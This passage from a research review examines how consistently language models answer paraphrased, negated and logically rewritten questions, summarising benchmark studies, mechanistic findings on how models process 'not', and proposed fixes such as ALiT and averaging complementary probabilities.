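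All the theorems are true, so a flip always means that the model rejects a theorem it had accepted. Thomas and Thomas also wrote a subtly false version of each theorem, for example by dropping a condition. Haiku accepted at least one rewording of 14.6% of the false versions it had first rejected, and rejected at least one rewording of 39.6% of the true theorems it had first accepted. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, the rates were 6.7% and 12.8%. Unfamiliar wording seems to make these models reject true theorems more often than it makes them accept false ones.

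Which model looks better can also depend on the type of rewording. Sonnet failed 16.7% of rewordings that reversed a comparison, such as changing √x ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ √x, and GPT-4o failed none. When the rewording replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet 6%. This change in ranking is based on few items, though, and Sonnet's failure rate on reversed comparisons was only 8.3% on the full set of 103 theorems.

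### Stable averages and unstable answers

In their first study, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions), and GSM8K and MATH-500 (math problems). The models came from the generations between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 and included open models from the Llama and Qwen families. All of them answered with random sampling turned off.

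Average accuracy across paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and always within 7.3. Results on individual questions changed much more, as the following examples show. The last column gives the share of families in which the model's answers received at least two different marks.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority result | Mismatch rate | Families with conflicting results |
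|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, GSM8K | 94.2% | 92.4% | 4.1% | 16.5% |

Faghih and colleagues attribute the stable averages to offsetting changes, since rewording turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. A leaderboard could therefore stay almost unchanged while many individual answers changed.

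Not every mismatch is a contradiction. On the two factual benchmarks, an answer could be correct, incorrect or "not attempted". Qwen3 1.7B got only about 1% of SimpleQA questions right but had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, so most of its mismatches must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. The mismatch rate also misses contradictions between two different wrong facts, because both count as incorrect.

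In some cases, any-wording accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher than accuracy on the original wording. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that models have knowledge they don't reliably retrieve. This is plausible for SimpleQA, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but it would be a poor inference for true/false questions, because tossing a coin for each of six wordings gives a 98% chance of being right at least once.

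To recover this knowledge, Faghih and colleagues had models write paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, with GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rising from 39.4% to 41.8%. But much of the gain came from attempting more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on attempted questions rose only from about 44% to 45%.

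The follow-up study by Faghih and colleagues separates the effect of wording from that of chance. Its newest model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, but this test used four older models, which answered each of seven wordings of a question five times at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording.

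Repeating one prompt five times overstates reliability. When Faghih and colleagues used five wordings instead, the chance that all five answers were right fell by 0.5 to 11.3 points, and the chance that at least one was right rose by 1.1 to 9.7 points.

If a model answers each of two wordings of a question correctly with probability p, independently, it gets both right with probability p² and at least one right with probability 2p − p². These add up to 2p, so when two models have the same average accuracy, the one that scores higher on one measure scores lower on the other by the same amount. With five wordings, about half of the 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points of each other ranked in opposite orders on the two measures.

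The best measure depends on how people use the model. One success in five may be enough if a program can test each answer and ask again, but family consistency is the better guide when nobody checks the answers.

Reasoning before answering has mixed effects. In the first study, it improved both accuracy and consistency for Qwen3 models on average. In the follow-up, it raised the family consistency of all six sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points and family consistency by 10.9. Reasoning may help more with questions that have to be worked out than with those that mainly require recall.

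In *InvariantBench*, Wasi, Khan and colleagues report much lower consistency. They gave 15 models 1,200 problems, each in four equivalent forms. Strong models lost only 1 to 5 points of accuracy when the form changed, but most models were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of problems. The best systems were fully consistent on more than 48%, and people on more than 98%. If full consistency requires a correct answer to all four forms, then a model that got each form right 47% of the time, with independent errors, would be fully consistent on about 5% of problems. The low scores could therefore reflect the difficulty of the problems as much as sensitivity to form, although the problems weren't difficult for people.

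### How much comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how testers score answers. One common method for multiple-choice questions picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write a reply. A model that could write the correct answer might still assign a low probability to the benchmark's wording of it.

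Hua and colleagues tested seven models released in 2024 and early 2025 with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the question. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote replies and another language model graded them, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

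*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes a remedy that keeps probability scoring. It gives every option several paraphrases, scores each option by its most probable version, and then compares the options. The wrong options get paraphrases too, so the right one has no special advantage.

The objection is a good reason to distrust large swings in average accuracy from tests that use probability scoring, but it doesn't explain the changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Only 73% of the questions got the same grade under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, but more than a quarter of the questions changed between right and wrong. The objection is also weaker against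 Faghih and colleagues' results on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, because the models there wrote free replies and language models graded them.

### The newest models on easy questions

Newer models are more accurate, which should by itself raise family consistency, because accuracy compounds across the questions in a family. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the test required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

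Compounding can account for a fall of this size. A model that must answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries has 16 chances to fail. At 97% accuracy with independent errors, it would score 61%. If compounding does explain the fall, a score of 85.8% means that errors are concentrated in a few families and that the models are quite dependable on the rest.

The exam isn't a pure test of paraphrase either, because its variants can change the objects or the layout as well as the wording (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model that counts the mugs correctly in one picture and miscounts them in another has made a mistake, but it hasn't given two answers to the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

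Kelly and colleagues also chose original questions that at least one of five previous-generation models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. The failure rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on randomly selected easy questions.

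## Negated and opposite questions

Negating a yes/no question is an answer-reversing rewrite, because exactly one of "The ground is wet" and "The ground is not wet" is true in any given case. (A double negation should restore the original answer, which Gu and Chen's benchmark also tests.)

A judge is inconsistent if it gives the same answer to a question and its negation, or if its probabilities for a claim and its opposite don't sum to one. Testing for either error requires exact opposites. "The token is red" and "The token is blue" are opposites only if the token must be one or the other, since otherwise a judge could rightly reject both.

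Negating a question that starts with "what" or "who" can produce a question with many correct answers. Any answer except Madrid is correct for "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model that answers Madrid to both that question and "What is the capital of Spain?" has made a mistake.

In 2020, Allyson Ettinger found that BERT, an early language model, was largely insensitive to negation when it filled in missing words. That year, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that similar models did not distinguish between "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...".

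### Repeating the original answer

Current models still make this mistake. Yoon and colleagues took questions about facts, logic puzzles and pictures from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so that "Who is the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" became "Who isn't the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" They kept 105,048 pairs of prompts and tested eight models on about half of them. They counted a pair only if the model had answered the original question correctly.

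| Model | Original questions correct | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

Llama and OLMo can't process pictures, so their figures cover four of the benchmarks. When models changed an answer, the new one was of the right type, such as another city, in 87% to 98% of cases.

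GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models in the table, also filtered the questions and graded the answers. The grading seems sound, though this dual role is a reasonable worry. On a sample of answers, Luna's judgments of whether the model had repeated itself matched the majority view of three of the researchers 98% of the time. Filtering was harder. Luna rejected 17% of the original pairs, often because "never" adds a claim about time (a city that isn't the capital now may once have been). The researchers also often disagreed with one another about "never".

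Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although we might expect confidence to make the answer easier to avoid. Models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, and they were especially likely to repeat the correct answer to the original question if it was one of these.

### How models process "not"

A language model processes a prompt in layers and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, attention heads update these lists with information from earlier tokens, and neurons update each token's list separately. The list at the last token of the prompt determines how the answer begins.

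Yoon and colleagues used activation patching to find out what "not" changes. They ran a model on a question and on its negation, copied part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and measured how far the model's preference moved between the two answers. They analysed four of the open models, using only pairs where the model had found an alternative. The figures below are for Gemma 3 12B.

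**The negation signal.** Most of the effect of "not" passes first to other words, especially those that describe the kind of answer wanted, such as "the capital of", and from them to the last token in the middle layers. Very little goes directly to the last token. At the last token, "not" shifts the model's activity in nearly the same direction whatever the question is about. (The average cosine similarity between the individual shifts and their mean is 0.853, where 1 means an identical direction.) When the researchers subtracted this average shift from the activity on a negated question, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift is therefore a cause of the changed answer, but it doesn't fully explain the change.

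**Suppression of the original answer.** Some attention heads normally use words such as "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid". When the prompt is negated, they attend less to those words. Restoring the information they would otherwise have retrieved made the model favour the original answer again.

**Promotion of an alternative.** Other heads attend more to words such as "the capital of", which raises the scores of cities in general. Removing these heads' output lowered scores across the whole category. A set of neurons then raises the scores of particular members of the category, such as Paris. Returning these neurons to their activity on the original question reduced the lead of the model's chosen alternative over other candidates.

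These neurons tend to promote similar candidates even when the original answers differ. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model suppresses the original answer and promotes a favoured candidate, rather than using the original answer to work out what to exclude. The model gets the question right if the favoured candidate ends up ahead. This would explain why models do badly when the favoured candidate is the answer they should avoid.

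In the failed cases, the same changes occur but are weaker. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. The researchers then tried to repair the failures by strengthening the changes:

- Removing what the selected heads retrieved from those words cut repetition from 100% to 94.9%.
- Doubling the change in the selected neurons cut it to 58.6%.
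- Doing both cut it to 57.6%.

So weak suppression by these heads explains few of the failures, and the neurons matter much more. The researchers selected neurons that widened the gap between the alternative and the original answer, so some of them may work by suppressing the original answer. More than half of the failures remained after both interventions, so they may have other causes. Zhejian Zhou and colleagues (2026), for example, trace failures to a separate shortcut in the late layers that overrides the model's processing of "not".

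### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak when the model is confident, training could make it stronger in those cases. Yoon and colleagues do this with a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) Let z be the scores on the original question and z′ the scores on its negation. ALiT exaggerates the change between them:

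target = z + β(z′ − z), with β ≥ 1.

It uses the smallest β that puts some alternative ahead of the original answer by a required margin. The margin is a fixed fraction of the original answer's lead on the original question, so a more confident answer needs a larger correction.

Suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris 4 on the original question, and adding "not" changes these to 7 and 6, so Madrid still scores higher. The changes are −3 and +2. The target multiplies both by β, which puts Paris ahead by (4 + 2β) − (10 − 3β) = 5β − 6. If the required margin is half of Madrid's original lead of 6, then 5β − 6 = 3, so β = 1.8 and the targets are 4.6 for Madrid and 7.6 for Paris. If Madrid had started at 6 instead of 10, the original changes would already have put Paris ahead by 3, more than the required margin of 1, so β would stay at 1. The model then learns to match the target on negated questions,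 with a penalty for changing its answers to the original ones.

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from one benchmark. The share of cases in which the model changed its answer when a question was negated rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on that benchmark, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five. Its average score on four tests of general ability fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Simpler methods had worse side effects. Two methods that penalise the original answer made the model change its answer almost every time on the training benchmark, but at most about half of the new answers were of the right kind. Training on example answers taught the model to give one stock reply per category, which made up about 92% of its answers on that benchmark. This hardly shows an understanding of "not", and it made the model worse when the stock reply was the answer to avoid, with the rate of changed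 answers falling from 34.2% to 18.8%. ALiT raised that rate to 40.2%, and to 67.1% when the favourite and the original answer differed, so the model still has more difficulty avoiding its favourite answers after ALiT. Both figures are well below ALiT's overall rates, so this breakdown must use a different sample or weighting.

All these tests use questions that rule out one answer and accept many others, so they don't show whether ALiT would help a model give opposite answers to "Is the ground wet?" and "Is the ground not wet?"

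### Whether odd questions test understanding

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" Someone who saw this question in a message might assume the "not" was a typo and answer "Madrid". A model trained on human conversation could do the same, and Yoon and colleagues' test would count this as a failure. Their check on the questions doesn't address the problem, because they told Luna to judge grammar, not naturalness.

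The favourite-answer effect is some evidence against this explanation. A reader who dismisses "not" as a mistake should do so whatever the answer is, but models repeated their original answer more often when it was also their usual reply to negated questions. Evidence from inside the models also suggests that they respond to "not" even when they fail, though too weakly. However, neither finding shows how often a model would fail on a question that someone had a reason to ask. For example, people do ask which of four listed drugs is not safe during pregnancy, and the list makes the purpose of "not" obvious.

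We should also be careful with the contrast between models and people, which relies on earlier psychological studies where people seemed to represent the un-negated meaning of a sentence first and then revise it. Yoon and colleagues note that later work found these steps less separate. The 37% to 71% range is therefore good evidence that models handle an unusual construction badly, but it is a poor estimate of how often they misread "not" in ordinary use.

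### Probabilities for a claim and its opposite

We can avoid odd questions by asking about two ordinary claims, exactly one of which is true. Imel and Qi (2026) did this in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, using simulations in which language models play people who influence one another's opinions. Each simulated person, or agent, sees a claim, its own current probability for the claim, its neighbours' probabilities and sometimes some evidence. It then reports a new probability, which the others see in the next round.

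To test an agent, the researchers replace the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p, but leave the evidence alone. Suppose that an agent gives "The token is red" a probability of 0.25 and its neighbours report 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. In the opposite version, the claim is "The token is blue", the agent starts at 0.75, and the neighbours report 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. If the token must be red or blue, both versions contain the same information. Writing q₀ and q₁ for the two new reports, the signed complement discrepancy is

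δ = q₀ + q₁ − 1,

and it should be zero. The complement discrepancy itself is the size of δ, without its sign.

On 2,304 states from a running simulation, the probabilities Qwen3 4B reported for a claim and its negation summed to 1.18 on average. An agent that used these numbers as prices would pay $1.18 for two tickets that together return exactly $1, which is a simple Dutch book. When the agents could also see the official source on the claim, the average sum fell to 0.89, so the error is not just a constant upward bias.

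Averages like these can hide errors in opposite directions. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, Qwen's sums averaged 1.19 but differed from 1 by an average of 0.33. For claims that the fact-checkers had refuted, the sums averaged 1.02 but still differed from 1 by an average of 0.29. Some of the opposites the researchers wrote for these claims weren't exact, because they also changed the claim's tense or strength.

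The researchers also built 24 small scenarios with exactly two possible outcomes each, such as a switch that is on or off, and tested Qwen, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B on them. All three models gave inconsistent reports, and the complement discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change produced by a paraphrase. This comparison isn't quite fair, because a paraphrase keeps every number in the prompt while the complement test changes them all, so some of the inconsistency could come from poor handling of numbers. The word "not" can't be the only cause, since neither outcome needed it. When the researchers replaced "is blue" with "is not red", Qwen and Llama became less consistent and Gemma became more consistent.

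When the evidence stated the outcome, about three quarters of the individual pairs from Qwen and from Llama were exactly consistent. The remaining errors persisted when the researchers averaged 80 answers to each request, so chance doesn't explain them.

The researchers next simulated two mirrored populations of agents. Eight agents started with probabilities between 0.20 and 0.80 for a claim, and eight others started with the complementary probabilities for its opposite. If every update were consistent, the two populations would remain mirror images. After five rounds, they no longer mirrored each other for any model. With evidence visible, the gap from a perfect mirror image stayed at roughly 0.23 to 0.28 for Qwen and grew for the other two models. Someone using such a simulation to study how opinions spread could therefore get different results depending on which of two opposite claims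 they used.

Imel and Qi's repair is to ask both questions and average the answers:

R = (q₀ + 1 − q₁)/2.

With reports of 0.70 for the claim and 0.48 for its opposite, R is 0.61 for the claim and therefore 0.39 for the opposite. The method also improves accuracy on average, measured by squared distance from the truth (the Brier loss). If the claim is true, the two reports put its probability at 0.70 and 0.52, with squared errors of 0.0900 and 0.2304, or 0.1602 on average. The squared error of 0.61 is 0.1521, which is lower by 0.0081, or δ²/4. The reduction is the same if the claim is false.

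This guarantee applies to a single pair of reports. In a simulation, the repaired numbers change what the agents see next, so the researchers ran the populations again. After five rounds, with evidence visible, the losses were:

| Model | Better of the two wordings | Worse of the two wordings | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.153 |
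| Gemma 3 4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.116 |

Averaging beat the better wording only for Gemma. It is still a sensible choice for someone who can't tell in advance which wording is better, but it takes two model calls per answer. The losses are high given that the evidence stated the correct answer. For comparison, an agent that always reported 0.5 would be perfectly consistent and have a loss of 0.25.

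The three models have only 3 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), and the researchers ran them in compressed form, so we can infer little about leading models from the size of these discrepancies. The same test can be used on any model that reports probabilities. Some methods for finding out what a model believes assume that the two probabilities sum to one.

### Yes and no in moral dilemmas

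Qwen tended to assign too much probability to whichever claim it was given. On moral questions, several models show the opposite tendency. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) asked models to advise people on realistic dilemmas or to answer as a person would. The first study in its preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

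A preference for inaction can look like a preference for answering "no", since people often ask whether to do something. In a second study, which had 490 participants in the preprint, Cheung and colleagues changed the phrasing of the question but kept the physical action the same. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their decisions depended on the phrasing, while people showed no such tendency. Such a model might reject a plan when asked whether to carry it out, but accept it when asked whether to call it off. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also leaned towards one answer in more naturalistic dilemmas, and people again did not.

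In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used 218 pairs of dilemmas to measure eight models' preference for inaction. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend can end its suffering. The first version asks whether you will have your friend kill the deer. In the second, your friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering No to both leaves the deer suffering in the first case and dead in the second. Gemma 3 12B answered No to both in 55.0% of pairs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 6.3%.

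These answers are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they seem. A person who thinks that causing a death is worse than allowing one, or who doesn't want to overrule a friend, could defend both answers. Because "no" always means inaction here, the test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for "no". The pairs overstate how common the pattern is, because the researchers chose dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these pairs and 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

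A model that rarely answers No to both questions can still be inconsistent by answering Yes to both. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 22.7% of pairs, the highest rate of the eight models. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced double No answers on average and made more pairs consistent, but it also increased double Yes answers. Asking them to argue against their first answer increased double No answers.

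Huang followed up Cheung and colleagues' work with newer models and separated several possible causes that a yes/no question mixes together, such as a bias toward the word "no" or toward whichever option the prompt lists last. Huang asked models whether they approved or opposed an action, listing Yes first in half of the prompts and No first in the rest. For each order, we can take the probability that the model endorses the action when Yes means endorsing it, and subtract the probability when No does. A model that is equally likely to endorse the action under both wordings scores 0, and one that always answers No scores −1.

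Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, scored −0.91 when the prompt listed Yes first. Huang's breakdown implies a score of about −0.49 when it listed No first. The average, −0.70, is the bias towards the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, is the bias towards the last option. Reasoning before answering brought the first score 0.70 closer to zero.

Models as a group don't simply lean towards "no". GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning, scored only −0.08, and would pass a simple test of opposite questions. But when Huang replaced Yes and No with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order and meaning, Luna showed a pull of 0.42 towards the option that affirmed the question. Luna may seem consistent on ordinary yes/no questions because an attraction to affirming and an aversion to the word "yes" cancel out.

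### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas from areas such as medicine, finance, law and war. Each dilemma was followed by a proposal that someone should, or should not, take an action, and the models had to agree or disagree. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store.

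The rates of agreement below follow from the published results. If "should" and "should not" were exact opposites, each row would sum to 100%.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the two aren't exact opposites. Someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required can disagree that a person should do it and also disagree that they should not. This could explain a sum below 100%, but not one above it. It probably explains little here, because only one of the 198 responses that people later examined took this position.

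Elkins and Chun's individual cases don't fit well with their suggestion that the small models react to words like "rob" and fail to process "not". In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small models always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. A model that ignored "not" would have agreed with both proposals, yet Elkins and Chun describe these answers as ignoring it. In the robbery case, the small models agreed 52% of the time that the man should rob the store and never agreed that he should not. If they had ignored "not", the two rates would have been about the same. The US commercial models agreed 40% of the time that he should and 2% of the time that he should not. These models seem to have rejected the sentence with "not" in it regardless of how they answered the one without it.

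Some of them may have used "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery. Two trained annotators read the 198 responses and found that 39 of the 102 scored as endorsing an action did not endorse it. In 25 of those 39, the model's stated reasons opposed the action. Averaged over all 16 models, the agree/disagree scores put endorsement at about 28% under "should" and 42% under "should not". The estimates based on the annotators' reading are 34% and 26%, which is a fall instead of a rise. The annotated sample is small, but it casts doubt on the largest swings. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a similar audit of 23 models, reports that small open models endorsed actions 80% of the time under "should not". That figure relies on the agree/disagree scores alone, so it probably overstates endorsement too.

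The format may have made the mismatch worse, because in the annotated study models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving their reasons. Huang removed such labels. Models read a dilemma and wrote in their own words what they would do, and a second model recorded the decision. Both model families used as recorders found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never recorded opposite decisions for the same response. The decisions also agreed closely with the models' ratings of the same actions on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). A tester checking whether a model's judgment about the robbery has changed would therefore do better to ask what the man should do than whether the model agrees that he should not rob the store.

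## Contraposition, De Morgan's laws and other logical rewrites

A tester can change much more in a sentence than a single "not" without changing its truth conditions. The table gives an example of each main logical rewrite.

| Rewrite | Sentence | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | If the alarm is on, the door is locked. | If the door is not locked, the alarm is not on. |
| Double negation | The door is locked. | It is not the case that the door is not locked. |
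| De Morgan | The cake doesn't contain both nuts and milk. | The cake doesn't contain nuts or it doesn't contain milk. |
| Quantifier exchange | Not every guest came. | At least one guest did not come. |
| Conversion | No fish are mammals. | No mammals are fish. |
| Obversion | All squares are rectangles. | No squares are non-rectangles. |
| "If" to "or" | If the alarm is on, the door is locked. | The alarm is not on, or the door is locked. |

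Some of these rewrites preserve meaning only for certain sentences. Conversion swaps the two terms, which is safe with "no" and "some" but not with "all", since all dogs are mammals but not all mammals are dogs. Contraposition works with "all" but not with "no". It would turn "No dogs are cats" into "No non-cats are non-dogs", which is false because a fish is both a non-cat and a non-dog.

Rewriting a statement using contraposition, double negation or De Morgan's laws doesn't introduce a new topic, so a change of topic can't justify different answers from a model to the original and the rewrite.

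### Short questions with one rewrite

Gu and Chen's benchmark, CRTBench, has 1,750 questions in 350 families, each with a base question and four rewrites. The families fall into seven categories of 50: propositional logic, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws, quantifiers, multi-step inference, nested negation and conditional fallacies. In April 2026, Gu and Chen tested five models on every question and reran two of the models at high reasoning effort. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

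The last five columns show how often the answer to a rewrite fitted the answer to the base question. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Base question right | Whole family right | Passive voice | Single negation | Double negation | Contraposition | Quantifier exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 84.6 | 72.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 70.0 |
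| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 94.0 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 94.3 | 98.6 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 90.0 |

De Morgan's laws caused almost no trouble. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% on them and every other model scored 100%.

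Compounding explains most of the gap between GPT-5.4-mini's 98.9% and its 60.3%. The rates for each type of rewrite imply that it got about 165 of the 1,750 questions wrong, or 9.4%. If those errors were independent, it would get about 61% of families entirely right. The distribution of the errors is more informative, with contraposition and double negation accounting for about 134 of them and passive voice for about 4.

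However, the benchmark labels some questions as contrapositives that aren't. A contrapositive is formed from a conditional or an "all" sentence, and the base question "Is it true that cats are mammals?" contains neither. The question labeled as its contrapositive asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. If all the nested negation families follow this pattern, about 50 of the 290 contraposition questions are mislabeled. Even then, GPT-5.4-mini must have failed at least 30 genuine contrapositives, because it got about 80 of the 290 questions wrong.

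Even a genuine contrapositive can make a question harder. A model given "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "It is raining" only has to apply the rule to conclude that the ground is wet. If the rule is instead "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", the model has to suppose that the ground is not wet and notice that this conflicts with the rain. People also find this second kind of inference harder. A model that gets only the second version wrong has still contradicted itself, but the cause may be a missed reasoning step rather than sensitivity to the wording.

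### More reasoning and the meaning of "all"

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's family consistency from 50% to 94% on nested negation, from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, and from 86% to 100% on propositional logic. On quantifiers, it cut family consistency from 92% to 20%, which cancelled the gains. Excluding the quantifier families, the model's consistency rose from 85.7% to 97.7%. Prompting models to think step by step had little effect, raising GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3% to 61.7% and leaving GPT-5.4's unchanged.

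Nearly all the quantifier failures were answers of "Cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 gave this answer to 5 of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with high effort. Gu and Chen count all 119 as wrong. They include the answers to 24 of the 50 base questions, so many of the inconsistent families contain plain errors.

These answers also conflict with Gu and Chen's description of the rates by rewrite as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the rewrite right. GPT-5.4 at high effort wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 38 double-negated quantifier questions, so it got at most 312 of the 350 double negations right, or 89.1%, but the published rate is 95.4%. The numbers would make sense if the rates count all matching answers, right or wrong. If so, the rise in GPT-5.4's double-negation rate from 93.1% to 95.4% is no evidence that it answered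 more of these questions correctly.

Gu and Chen attribute the "Cannot be determined" answers to overcautious hedging. Another study suggests a different explanation. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, tested eight models on inferences from a single sentence of the form "All S are P", "No S are P", "Some S are P" or "Some S are not P". In one of their tasks, a model had to assume that one such sentence was true and say whether another was true, false or undetermined. OpenAI's o3 scored at least 98.8% on eight of the twelve combinations and did badly on the other four:

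| Given | Judge | Expected answer | o3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All S are P | Some S are P | True | 38.0% |
| All S are P | No S are P | False | 22.8% |
| No S are P | Some S are not P | True | 28.6% |
| No S are P | All S are P | False | 35.6% |

These are exactly the four combinations where the expected answer depends on there being at least one S. Aristotle's logic assumes there is one. Modern logic does not, and it counts both "All unicorns are white" and "No unicorns are white" as true if there are no unicorns, so "undetermined" is the right answer in all four cases by modern standards. The prompt specified "classical categorical logic", by which Jiang and colleagues mean Aristotle's, but "classical logic" is also the usual name for the modern kind. They take o3's results as a sign of unstable logical standards, but o3 seems to apply the modern standard fairly steadily.

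GPT-5.4 may have abstained for the same reason, if the quantifier questions in CRTBench move from "all" to "some". Gu and Chen print no example of these questions, so we can't check whether they do. Their figures count against this explanation, because they imply that GPT-5.4 abstained on only 5 of the 50 contrapositive versions, which should raise the same doubt about existence. A tester could test the explanation by adding "There is at least one S" to every question and seeing whether the abstentions disappear.

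In another task, Jiang and colleagues had models carry out conversion, obversion and contraposition themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.4% right and o3 97.9%, but GPT-4.1 got 60.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57.4%, and four open models between 16.4% and 43.8%. The task partly tests vocabulary, because the basic prompt names the operation without explaining it. Adding a definition and an example raised accuracy on contraposition by 74 points for the two models with about 70 billion parameters.

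The answer key is also debatable in places. Gemini scored only 10% on contraposing "No S are P", where the expected answer is that no valid contrapositive exists. But obversion turns "No S are P" into "All S are non-P", and the key elsewhere counts the step from "All S are P" to "Some P are S" as valid. The same step here gives "Some non-P are S", and obverting that gives "Some non-P are not non-S", which is a weakened contrapositive of the original. A model that reached this answer by following the key's own rules would be marked wrong.

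### Longer problems

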